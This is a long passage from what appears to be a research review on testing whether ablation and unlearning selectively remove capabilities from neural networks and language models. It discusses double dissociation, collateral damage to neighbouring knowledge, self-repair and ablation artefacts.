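In the softplus network, 74 percent of units mostly served one of the two tasks, and lesions to those units separated the tasks well. In the tanh network, only 30 percent of units mostly served one task. Lesioning the units chosen for each task produced no double dissociation, and a search for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. But lesioning certain directions, rather than individual units, could impair either task without much damage to the other. If the researchers had lesioned only individual units, they would have concluded that the tanh network had no separable parts.

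For language models, the evidence is much more limited. Saha and colleagues looked for separate directions for grammar and meaning in three models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They tested the result by checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the "meaning" block were paraphrases and those in the "grammar" block had the same structure. In Pythia-410M, using a general linear matrix instead of only reordering neurons raised the grammar block's relative advantage at finding sentences with the same structure from 0.33 to 0.94, and the meaning block's advantage at finding paraphrases from 0.16 to 0.66.

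These scores show that the two kinds of information are available in different directions. But no model had to write or understand anything after losing one of them, so the experiment did not show an impaired ability or a double dissociation in behaviour. The paper's abstract describes grammar and meaning as dissociating "under subspace ablation", which suggests more than a retrieval test can show. The researchers suggest behavioural tests as a next step.

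### Can the search create the separation?

A flexible search might produce a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues trained each matrix so that one block contained enough information for task A and the other enough for task B, and during training they kept the version that came closest to a double dissociation. With 256 units and so many possible directions, they might have found a split that worked only by luck.

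Their controls make this unlikely for the small networks. In the motion and colour experiment, the average index in these tests was 0.261. It fell to 0.0009 when they chose the directions at random but kept the amount of stretching in each matrix the same, and to 0.010 when they repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers. They also measured the final effects on new trials.

Another control used pairs of tasks that ought to share machinery. One pair involved comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and the other involved the same comparison with and without a second set of stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favourable settings, the general linear search reached an index of only 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. These low values also help address the concern that a lesion might merely remove a task's label, leaving the network without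 information about which task to perform. Every task has a separate label, so if removing one were enough to produce a dissociation, the closely related tasks should have dissociated too.

These controls show that the search fails when there is little to find, though they don't prove that the blocks correspond to natural parts of the network. The same failure has yet to be shown for the aphasia search. Researchers looking for a "hacking" direction in a language model could use similar controls with little extra work. They could shuffle the labels on the training texts, try random directions of the same size, and try to separate two halves of the same subject. If the two halves separated as cleanly as hacking and biology, the method would be too flexible to be much use as evidence.

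### Necessary, readable, repairable, transferable

A lesion that passes all these tests still leaves open what the damaged part was doing. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence about this:

- **Necessity:** disabling the part harms the ability.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read information about the task from the part's activations.
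- **Repair:** putting the part's original activations back reverses the harm on the same question.
- **Transfer:** moving the activations to a different question makes the model carry out the first question's operation there.

The motion and colour networks show that a network can contain information along a direction in its activations without depending on that direction. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a point.

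Quirke studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using six types of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, clock times and, as a control, simple facts. For each of the 18 combinations of model and question type, Quirke looked for up to five heads whose removal harmed that type more than any other. In 13 of the 18, Quirke found a set that counted as cleanly selective.

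In some of these results, two lesions each mainly impair a different capability. The two rows below show how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3-8B. Quirke reports the largest loss on any other type of question, so the loss on the spared type is at most that large.

| Heads disabled | Arithmetic | Properties of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic heads | 0.166 | At most 0.005 |
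| Digit heads | At most 0.014 | 0.545 |

Some of the other sets of heads are less selective than the label "cleanly selective" suggests. Disabling Llama's date heads lowered the score for dates by 1.206 and the score for another type of question by 0.721. There were also only 25 questions of each type. The loss from disabling Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic heads had looked specific to arithmetic in log-probabilities, but not when Quirke tried 120 arithmetic questions and counted exact answers. Disabling the heads spoiled 9.2 percent of the arithmetic answers and up to 10 percent of answers to another type of question.

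The most instructive case is Qwen's handling of clock times. Disabling the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, reducing its probability to about 15 percent of the original value. The largest drop on any other type of question was 0.486. A classifier could read information about the task from the heads. Restoring the most important head's original activations while the model read the question repaired 82 percent of the damage, compared with 6 percent when they were restored only at the answer. These results would be consistent with a head that carries information about whether to add or subtract hours.

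Quirke tested that idea by taking the head's activations from a question about adding time and inserting them into a matching question about subtracting it. This raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209. In a control where both questions called for the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The head's activations seem to carry a good deal of general information about the question they came from, with no sign of an instruction to add. Without the control, the first result could easily have been mistaken for evidence of an addition head.

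None of the heads that Quirke tested in this way passed the transfer test cleanly. However, the full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation type, and a failure is hard to interpret. In a known case, the method raised success on a comparison task from 26.7 to 80 percent when the prompt didn't state the task, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The tests on attention heads were much closer to the second situation. The heads could also have failed because the instruction to add is spread over many heads or sits in the feed-forward layers.

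A developer doesn't need to show transfer to claim a selective loss, but does need to show it to claim that the disabled part was where the model did its time arithmetic. Without that evidence, the second claim could be wrong in the same way that psychologists would have mislabelled the two sites in Plaut's network if they had seen only its reading scores.

The repair test is more directly useful to someone trying to remove a capability, because it shows when the model uses a part. Qwen's most important arithmetic head behaved very differently from the clock-time head. Restoring its activations at the answer repaired all of the damage, but restoring them while the model read the question repaired only 2 percent. The head seems to help the model produce its answer, possibly after other parts have worked out the sum. If so, disabling the head would lower arithmetic scores but leave most of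 the model's ability to calculate intact.

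## Which other abilities must be shown to survive?

Every test draws on more than one ability, a problem psychologists call task impurity. To answer a multiple-choice question about a virus, a model has to read English, follow technical vocabulary, know some general biology, know the particular fact and pick a letter. An edit that damages any of these abilities can lower the score.

The most informative comparison ability is therefore a near neighbour of the target, one that makes almost all the same demands. Suppose an edit has lowered a model's score on questions about dangerous viruses. Different comparison tests would rule out different explanations:

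| Test that the edited model still passes | Explanation that becomes unlikely |
|---|---|
| History, multiple choice | It can no longer read questions or pick letters |
| Cell biology, multiple choice | It has lost general biology or the vocabulary |
| Vaccine design, multiple choice | It has lost virology as a whole |

Only the last test comes close to showing that the loss is limited to dangerous knowledge. Even then, the two tests should be about equally sensitive to general damage, which the developer can check by running both on copies of the model with added noise.

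### Near and far comparisons

A broad test such as MMLU is a far comparison, and it catches severe damage. *Cascade* (2026) reports two unlearning methods that lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on WMDP-Cyber from 40.36 percent to about 23.5, so they look equally effective on that test. On MMLU, the original model scored 62.21. It scored 63.75 after one method and 26.89 after the other, called PDU, which is close to guessing.

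Local damage is much harder to see in a broad average. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, made the same Llama model forget four topics in turn: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They wrote comparison questions at graded distances from each topic. The nearest ask about the same subject but not the forgotten events, such as when the space shuttle Challenger first flew. These are the results, in percent:

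| Version | Target facts still known | Nearest questions | Most distant topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.0 | 44.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GradDiff | 38.0 | 17.3 | 47.0 | 57.2 |
| PDU | 33.0 | 30.7 | 56.4 | 58.5 |
| NPO | 29.0 | 24.0 | 45.4 | 58.2 |
| JensUn | 14.0 | 25.3 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| JensUn++ | 3.0 | 38.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 |

No method changed the MMLU score by as much as a point, yet GradDiff cut the model's score on the nearest questions from 44.0 to 17.3. The nearest set is small (the scores are consistent with a total of 75 questions), so gaps of a few points mean little, but this drop is too large to dismiss. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that collateral damage is concentrated near the forget set, so their method trains the model more often on the most vulnerable neighbours.

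JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' method, removed the most target knowledge and did the least damage to the model's answers on the most closely related questions. Most of the heavy losses under the other methods were therefore avoidable, and they aren't evidence that the model stored the disaster and the shuttle's earlier flights inseparably.

### Reserving a part of the network

If a developer decides before training what to remove, the network itself can be built for the purpose. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version of this selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to a small removable part. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The procedure has five steps:

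1. Reserve 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in every layer.
2. When the model trains on a biology article, let it process the text normally but update only the reserved parameters.
3. For a random tenth of the other articles, set the reserved parameters to zero during processing, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
4. Train normally on the remaining articles, updating everything.
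5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Once the reserved part has started to handle biology, unlabelled biology tends to update that part too. This limits how much biology the rest of the model learns in step 4 from articles on medicine or chemistry, which contain plenty of it. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model that learned English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabelled amount.

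For the Wikipedia model, they compared SGTM with simply leaving articles out of the training data. A weak filter left out biology, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology. They measured log loss on unseen articles, but a difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into training compute. In ordinary models, loss ℓ falls with compute C roughly as

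ℓ = α·C^(−β)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each group of subjects. Solving for C gives the compute that an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table shows how much less this is than the compute for the full, unfiltered model:

| Version | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
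| SGTM, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A figure of 99 percent means an ordinary model would reach the same biology loss with a hundredth of the compute. The negative figures arise because the filtered models trained on more text about everything else in place of the biology text.

SGTM removed the most biology. It damaged the neighbouring subjects far less than the strict filter did, but far more than the weak filter did. Medicine, chemistry and earth science lost more than a third of their equivalent compute. The general-knowledge column shows only a 5 percent penalty on history and culture, so the removal would look clean from that column alone.

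Much of the biology deficit existed before the deletion. With the reserved part still in place, the model had an 85 percent penalty on biology because so few parameters could learn from the biology articles. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version with more reserved neurons and some parameters that articles on any subject could update. Its biology penalty was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent afterwards. This version gives better evidence that a model had an ability and then lost it, although it removed less in the end.

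SGTM's model was also slow to relearn biology. The researchers trained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model's biology loss. The model treated with RMU, the method that pushes activations in a random direction, needed 50 steps. SGTM needed 350, the same as the strict filter, and the weak filter needed 325. Because SGTM's model was slightly worse in general, which might slow any learning, the researchers repeated the comparison with filtered models that had stopped training early. SGTM still took about as long as the weak filter, but its biology loss fell faster at first, so the deletion had probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

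A double dissociation would need a second deletion. Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with military topics as the target and got similar results. Giving both tests to the biology and military models would easily supply the missing results.

### Does entanglement cause collateral damage?

Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations or parameters. Researchers have long expected it to increase the collateral damage from removal, but most of their evidence came from varying the data or the unlearning method on a fixed model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the model instead. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. They used SGTM only to vary entanglement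 and never deleted the reserved part.

To check that effect, they averaged each passage's final-layer activations and measured how far biology passages lay from the others. On all three measures, the separation grew with more SGTM, and it changed most between 40 and 60 percent. SGTM had treated the neighbouring subjects and the rest alike, so they used the separation between those two groups as a control. It also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

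They then applied three unlearning methods, WGA, WDR and RMU, to all six models. WGA combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent that gives extra weight to words the model predicts confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the parameters away from their original values. The researchers compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in biology loss. They also stopped an edit once biology loss slightly exceeded that of a model trained without biology, because they reasoned that any further rise would reflect general damage.

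The table compares the most disentangled models with the model that had no SGTM. None of the three edits used text from the neighbouring subjects.

| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Lower on average, with overlapping errors |

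The WGA result is the most convincing because the benefit extended to subjects that the edit did nothing to protect. RMU did so little damage to any model that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20 percent SGTM did about as well as the most disentangled ones. Wybitul and colleagues suggest that RMU's damage to neighbouring subjects was too slight for them to detect an ordering.

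The experiment rules out differences in data or method as the explanation, but SGTM could have changed more than entanglement, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, it may have changed how much biology the models knew. Shilov and colleagues' model had a reserved part of the same size and was poor at biology even before deletion. If the most disentangled models here were also poor at it, a 0.4 rise in their loss may not represent the same amount of forgotten biology as it does in the ordinary model. Comparing models that start with equal biology loss would help settle this.

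If the result holds up, an edit that leaves chemistry intact in one model may damage it in a more entangled model that scores the same on every test. The result also suggests that separation comes in degrees, since disentangling the models reduced the damage by at most a factor of four.

### Should dependent abilities survive?

Leaving biology articles out of training made Shilov and colleagues' model slightly worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science. So it is unclear whether an edit that removes biology should leave performance in those subjects unchanged or reduce it by the same amount.

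Yoon and colleagues, who judge unlearning by comparison with a reference model, think that unlearning should also weaken a "derived capability", an ability that the removed data helped to create and that extends beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions that it took without permission from another company's model, and later has to unlearn them. If the edited model refuses the copied problems but is still better at new ones because it was trained on those solutions, the data still influence it. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that extra skill, the edited model should lack it too. By the same standard, the edited model should keep any ability that the reference model has.

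People who worry about misuse, however, usually want a model to lose the harmful uses of an ability and keep the harmless ones intact. Ronchetti (2026) takes this position in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, even when the two uses have much in common. Checking that a patch has fixed a software flaw shares vocabulary, syntax and reasoning with exploiting the flaw, as designing a vaccine does with making a virus spread more easily. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model would have learned vaccine design without the dangerous texts.

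Ronchetti argues that ordinary retain sets cannot achieve this, because general web text protects trivia and common programming but leaves the harmless skills closest to the target exposed. The proposed method instead collects harmless questions that match the hazardous ones and finds the main directions of the activations they produce at a given layer. If the columns of V are those directions, at right angles and of length one, then

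P = I − VVᵀ

removes them from any activation. The method replaces a proposed change to the weights, ΔW, with ΔW·P. For an activation h that lies entirely along the protected directions, P·h = 0, so the edit has no effect on it. Real activations lie only mostly along these directions, and the edit can still change the remainder.

The results suggest that protecting the most closely related abilities can limit how much of the target capability a developer can remove. One version of the method kept accuracy on matched harmless questions at 99.6 percent or higher, but it lowered the WMDP-Cyber score only from 41.1 to 39.1 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4 to 31.5 percent in Granite-4.2-3B. Another version did much better in Qwen3.5-4B, where compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5 to 3.9 percent and accuracy on the harmless questions stayed at 100 percent. Harmless-question accuracy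 this close to 100 percent may reflect a ceiling effect.

Yoon and colleagues object to calling such methods machine unlearning, but not to using them. The two sides mostly have different goals, and each standard suits some of them. A court that orders a company to delete stolen data has reason to care about the reference model, while a company that wants to help hospitals but not attackers has little reason to care about it.

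The choice of standard changes how we should judge the losses in Shilov and colleagues' experiment. By the reference standard, the neighbouring subjects should have lost about as much under SGTM as under the weak filter, which was 7 percent, so SGTM's 38 percent is much too high. By the dual-use standard, even a 7 percent loss counts as damage. The weak filter is an imperfect reference, because its model was trained on extra chemistry and medicine in place of the missing biology. Without that extra training, the loss would probably have been greater than 7 percent.

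Before testing, a developer should therefore state which standard applies. Otherwise almost any result can count as a success. If chemistry declines, the developer can call it a derived capability, and if it doesn't, the developer can call the edit selective.

### Choosing the questions

Testing neighbouring abilities is informative only if the edit affected more than the exact questions used to train the model. An edit that made a model fail 50 memorised questions and changed nothing else would spare every neighbouring ability while removing almost none of the target. So a developer also needs to test questions about the target that weren't used in the edit, and to show that the model fails them while still answering questions about neighbouring abilities.

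Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested for this with claims from published papers. They wrote up to eight questions about each claim, in four formats, and divided them into two forget sets that covered the same claims. They then made a model unlearn one set and tested it on both. In one experiment with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and computer science papers, unlearning the first set lowered accuracy on it from 94.2 to 58.2 percent. Accuracy on the second set fell only from 89.2 to 88.2 percent, so the model had mostly lost answers to particular questions.

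This pattern was common but not universal. When the researchers unlearned the second set instead, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on that set and by 15.9 points on the first. Forgetting also tended to spread between the sets for papers with fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suspect that claims from these papers appear in fewer contexts in the training data, which makes them easier to disturb. If so, the neighbours should be about as well known as the target.

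Peleg and colleagues varied the questions more systematically. For the Challenger disaster, some questions name the event and ask for a fact, some give the fact and ask for the event, and others refer to the event indirectly. After RMU with a narrow training set, the model gave only 4 percent of the facts when asked directly, down from 92 percent. It still answered correctly every time the question gave the fact and asked for the event. RMU also left performance on distant topics almost unchanged (44.8 percent, down from 47.6), but that is weak evidence of precision because so much of the target knowledge survived.

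They also wrote controls for wording. One question is about the depth of Challenger Deep, an ocean trench that shares only its name with the shuttle. Another is about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which has the same form as a question about how long the shuttle flew. GradDiff, with the same narrow training set, lowered accuracy from 70 to 42 percent on questions with a shared word and from 36 to 6 percent on questions with a shared form. RMU reacted to the word "Challenger" with a capital letter but not to "challenger" without one. Comparison questions chosen only for their subject would not reveal failures like these.

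The format of the answer matters too. Paul and colleagues' comparison sets included 418 questions on other content from the same papers. After OLMo unlearned the first forget set, its mistakes on these questions rose from about 69 to 117. None of the 117 were on the 129 multiple-choice questions, but 94 were on the 152 questions that asked whether one statement explains another. The model often judged both statements correctly but got the link between them wrong. Some of these mistakes probably predate the edit, but a test with only multiple-choice questions, like those in WMDP and MMLU, would have made the neighbouring knowledge look intact.

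A comparison set also loses much of its value once the edit has trained on it. When Paul and colleagues applied a method with a retain objective to Llama-3-8B and medical papers, accuracy on both comparison sets rose, in one case from 82.7 to 94.5 percent, probably because the method had trained on the comparison material. Only the far test, MMLU, revealed the damage, with accuracy falling from 64.8 to 47.3 percent. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the neighbouring subjects out of every edit, and Peleg and colleagues by reserving their five most distant groups of topics for testing.

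Finally, the intact model must be able to answer the questions. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that a forget set may not match the knowledge a model had, in which case wrong answers to its questions afterwards are weak evidence of removal. The same applies to comparison questions, since a model can't lose knowledge it never had. Peleg and colleagues' original Llama model answered only 44 percent of the nearest questions correctly, so fewer than half of them could reveal a loss.

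If a developer keeps only the questions that the intact model got right, some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, so the score would drop on a retest even if nobody had edited the model. The developer can avoid mistaking this drop for damage by using one wording to choose the questions and a different wording of the same questions to test both the intact and the edited model.

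## Can the rest of the network hide or exaggerate the damage?

Well-chosen questions show what a damaged model can still do, but not what the missing part used to do, because the rest of the network also reacts to the damage. Other parts may take over the lost work, which is called compensation, so performance stays high even though the model normally relied on the missing part. Conversely, the damage may disturb healthy parts, so performance falls even though the missing part never did the work.

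### Two routes to one result

Patients often compensate by changing strategy. Subtractivity allows this because it rules out only new parts. Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when structurally different systems can each produce the same result. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* gives the example of lifting a cup with either hand.

*Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* (Price and Friston, 2002) explains why it is hard to detect degeneracy, where either of two systems is enough to do a task. If a healthy person uses both systems at once, a brain scan can't show that one would have been enough. If a patient loses one of them, performance may stay normal, so the lesion doesn't show what the lost system could do. The paper recommends alternating between lesion studies and scans of both patients and healthy people.

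Researchers who study animals can damage both systems on purpose. *Methods matter* describes two brain areas, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either area causes only a temporary deficit, but permanent damage to both causes a lasting one. A researcher who damaged only one area at a time might have concluded that neither was needed.

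A part that serves two tasks can look specific to one of them if only the other has a backup, as in Chater's example of writing and picking fruit. In a network, the same attention heads might serve both hacking and ordinary programming, with a backup only for programming. Ablating those heads would abolish hacking and spare programming.

### Damage at a distance

In 1914, the neurologist Constantin von Monakow coined the term diaschisis for changes in brain function far from an injury, in tissue that is intact but has lost input from the injured area. For example, a stroke on one side of the brain often reduces blood flow and metabolism in the opposite half of the cerebellum. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (Jia, Sheng and Naeije, 2025) pooled 66 studies of 3,021 patients and estimated that 53 percent had some form of diaschisis. The estimate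 ranged from 28 to 67 percent depending on the type of scan. Reduced blood flow doesn't necessarily mean a lost ability, and *Diaschisis* (2014) notes that early imaging studies only partly confirmed the clinical importance of the idea.

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) provide better evidence about behaviour in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, which compares brief inactivation with permanent lesions. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, then injected the motor cortex of five rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Those five became much worse at the task. But rats with permanent lesions over a far larger area of motor cortex had performed normally in their first test, 5 to 10 days after surgery. In one rat that received both treatments, even the weakest dose of the drug disrupted its movements, but a later lesion had no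 visible effect.

Zebra finches showed the same contrast. Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif, a small area that sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. Within about 20 minutes, the birds' song resembled the babble of a young bird. Five other birds with permanent lesions to Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

To find out what happened in between, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, HVC's activity dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs were back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern by the third. The rats, and the birds with lesions on both sides, had recovered without practicing the task. A simulation suggested that HVC's neurons made up for losing some of their usual input by later becoming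 easier to excite.

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* gives two possible explanations for recovery after a lesion. Either the damaged area was never directly involved, or another area compensated. The recordings favour the first explanation for the finches, because HVC returned to its old pattern of activity instead of developing a new one. Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in song permissive, meaning that HVC needed Nif's input to keep working, but the input didn't carry the information that made up the song.

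Ablation resembles the injection more than the lesion, because a researcher disables some neurons and tests the model immediately. The model has no time to learn a new strategy, but it also has no time to adjust to missing input. Unlike HVC, a network with fixed parameters never adjusts by itself, so a false deficit could last as long as the neurons stay disabled.

### Self-repair in language models

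Compensation can still occur while a network with fixed parameters computes a single answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named person played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

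When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, the total effect on the preferred answer's logit was usually smaller than the layer's direct contribution, even though disrupting later layers could have made it larger. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some feed-forward layers that normally pushed the logit down did so less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so a layer that normally added 1.0 would seem to add only about 0.3.

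One suspected cause was dropout, which switches off random units during training and so favors networks that have backups, but this version of Chinchilla was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, across several families of models and on ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

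where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next word. If a head normally adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the response more than made up for the loss, and the correct word's logit rose.

A small loss can have different causes. Suppose part A adds 2.0 to the correct answer's logit, but removing A lowers the logit by only 0.5. Part B might be a backup that adds 0.2 while A is working and 1.7 when A is removed. Or B might be a counterweight that subtracts three quarters of whatever A adds, while other parts of the network add 1.7.

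| Parts removed | Logit if B is a backup | Logit if B is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| A | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| A and B | 0.0 | 1.7 |

In both networks, A contributes four times as much as the drop in performance when it is removed. In the network with a backup, removing A lowers performance by 0.5 and removing B lowers it by 0.2, so both look unimportant, but removing them together lowers it by 2.2. In the network with a counterweight, removing B as well as A makes no further difference, so a developer who wants to abolish the ability has to look for the other parts that contribute to it.

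*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from GPT-2 small. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, the model should name Mary. Much of this ability comes from three attention heads. Removing them lowered Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

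Researchers usually don't know where the backups are, and testing every combination of heads would take far too long. Gong and colleagues therefore remove the main heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters afterward. With this method, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage. The figure fell to about 40 percent, no better than guessing, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the three main heads.

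The method worked much less well elsewhere. Across four kinds of head, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair each head carried out. A developer who uses it to choose a joint lesion may therefore miss some backups, and an ability that survives the lesion could still depend on the original part in normal use.

A joint lesion also needs controls, since removing enough parts will ruin any ability. The developer can add random heads to the original lesion in place of the suspected backups, and test both hacking and programming each time. If hacking fails only when the suspected backups are removed, and programming survives, the loss is selective. If programming fails too, the earlier result probably depended on a backup for programming.

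### Was the backup waiting?

The word "backup" suggests a part that does nothing until it detects a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models as they judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons by degrees. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the signal as it was, λ = 0 removes it, and λ = −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite verdict. For most of the later parts that they measured, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

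E(λ) = own + γ·λ

Here γ is how strongly the part responds to the signal, and "own" is what it contributes when the signal is absent. If a part responded only after a failure, its contribution would have stayed level at first and then risen. Instead, 68 of 81 parts had a slope reliably different from zero, and in 52 of them the slope was negative. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

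This can be compatible with the idea of a backup, because a part can respond in proportion throughout and still end up taking over the task. Both versions of part B in the table have γ = −1.5. The backup has own = 1.7, which gives 0.2 at λ = 1 and 1.7 at λ = 0. The counterweight has own = 0, which gives −1.5 and 0. Whether the part takes over depends on "own", which a joint lesion helps to reveal. Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from a single task with one-word answers, and compensation may look different in longer answers.

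### What goes in the gap?

Every ablation replaces a part's output with some other value, because later layers still need an input from it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which the replacement can do harm. The first is deletion, the loss of information that the part carried, and only this harm shows what the part was for. The second is spoofing, the insertion of misleading information, which makes the network respond as if it had received a different input or puts it in a state that never arose in training.

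An invented neuron shows how spoofing works. Suppose its activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the matching false one. Setting it to 0 doesn't make it neutral, because 0 is well below 4 and later layers may read it as an extreme form of "false". On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the dose for a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the activation for the opposite statement minus the activation for the statement being tested. For the true statement, m = 5 and Δ = −2, so a value of 0 gives λ = −5. For the false statement Δ = 2, so λ = +5. Zeroing the neuron would push the model towards the wrong verdict on true statements and the right verdict on false ones.

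Now suppose another neuron has the reverse pattern, 4 for true and 6 for false. Zeroing it would push every verdict towards "true". A researcher who zeroed each neuron in turn could find a perfect double dissociation between recognising truths and recognising falsehoods, caused entirely by setting the activations to zero.

Replacing the activation with the neuron's average is safer but not always neutral. With an average of 5, the dose for the first pair of statements is 0. But if another pair gives activations of 5.2 and 5.0, the same replacement gives that pair's first statement a dose of −1, which is the full signal for the wrong verdict. Resampling, which takes the activation from another randomly chosen input, avoids values that never occur, but it may bring in that input's answer. The result depends on the input chosen, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 inputs.

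Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M_a(X), M(X)) ]

M(X) is the intact model's output for input X, M_a(X) is the output with the part fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less harm on average. A resampled value, for instance, amounts to a random choice among constants, so its average harm can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any extra harm from another such method must therefore come from spoofing. Li and Janson compared the methods on the same naming task in GPT-2 small:

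| Method | Replacement | Harm from optimal ablation, as a share of this method's harm |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Mean | The part's average output | 33.0% |
| Resample | Its output for another input | 17.7% |

The percentages are for the median component, so for a typical head or feed-forward layer, almost nine tenths of the apparent damage from zeroing was not due to missing information. But in one model from the study of 46 tasks, zeroing did much less damage than inserting values from a problem with a different answer.

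Ablation can also hide damage for a purely arithmetical reason. Before producing logits, a language model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct word's logit when nothing else responds:

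Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the logit was 15, the head added 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers. Multiplying all the logits by the same number can't change which answer ranks first, so rescaling alone doesn't affect accuracy. It matters for studies that measure logits or probabilities, and researchers can check for it by holding S at its original value.

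A claim of selective loss is much stronger if the same pattern appears with mean, resampled and optimal replacements. If the pattern appears only with zeros, the zeros themselves may be responsible. A developer who plans to release the model with those neurons deleted should still report the zeroing result, because it shows how the released model will behave, but that result would be weak evidence about what the neurons did.

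### Working around the loss

The compensation described so far takes place within a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning has many more ways to compensate. If it can no longer multiply two numbers in one step, it may still manage by breaking the problem into additions. If it can run code, it doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. A model that has lost a fact about a software flaw may find it by searching the web.

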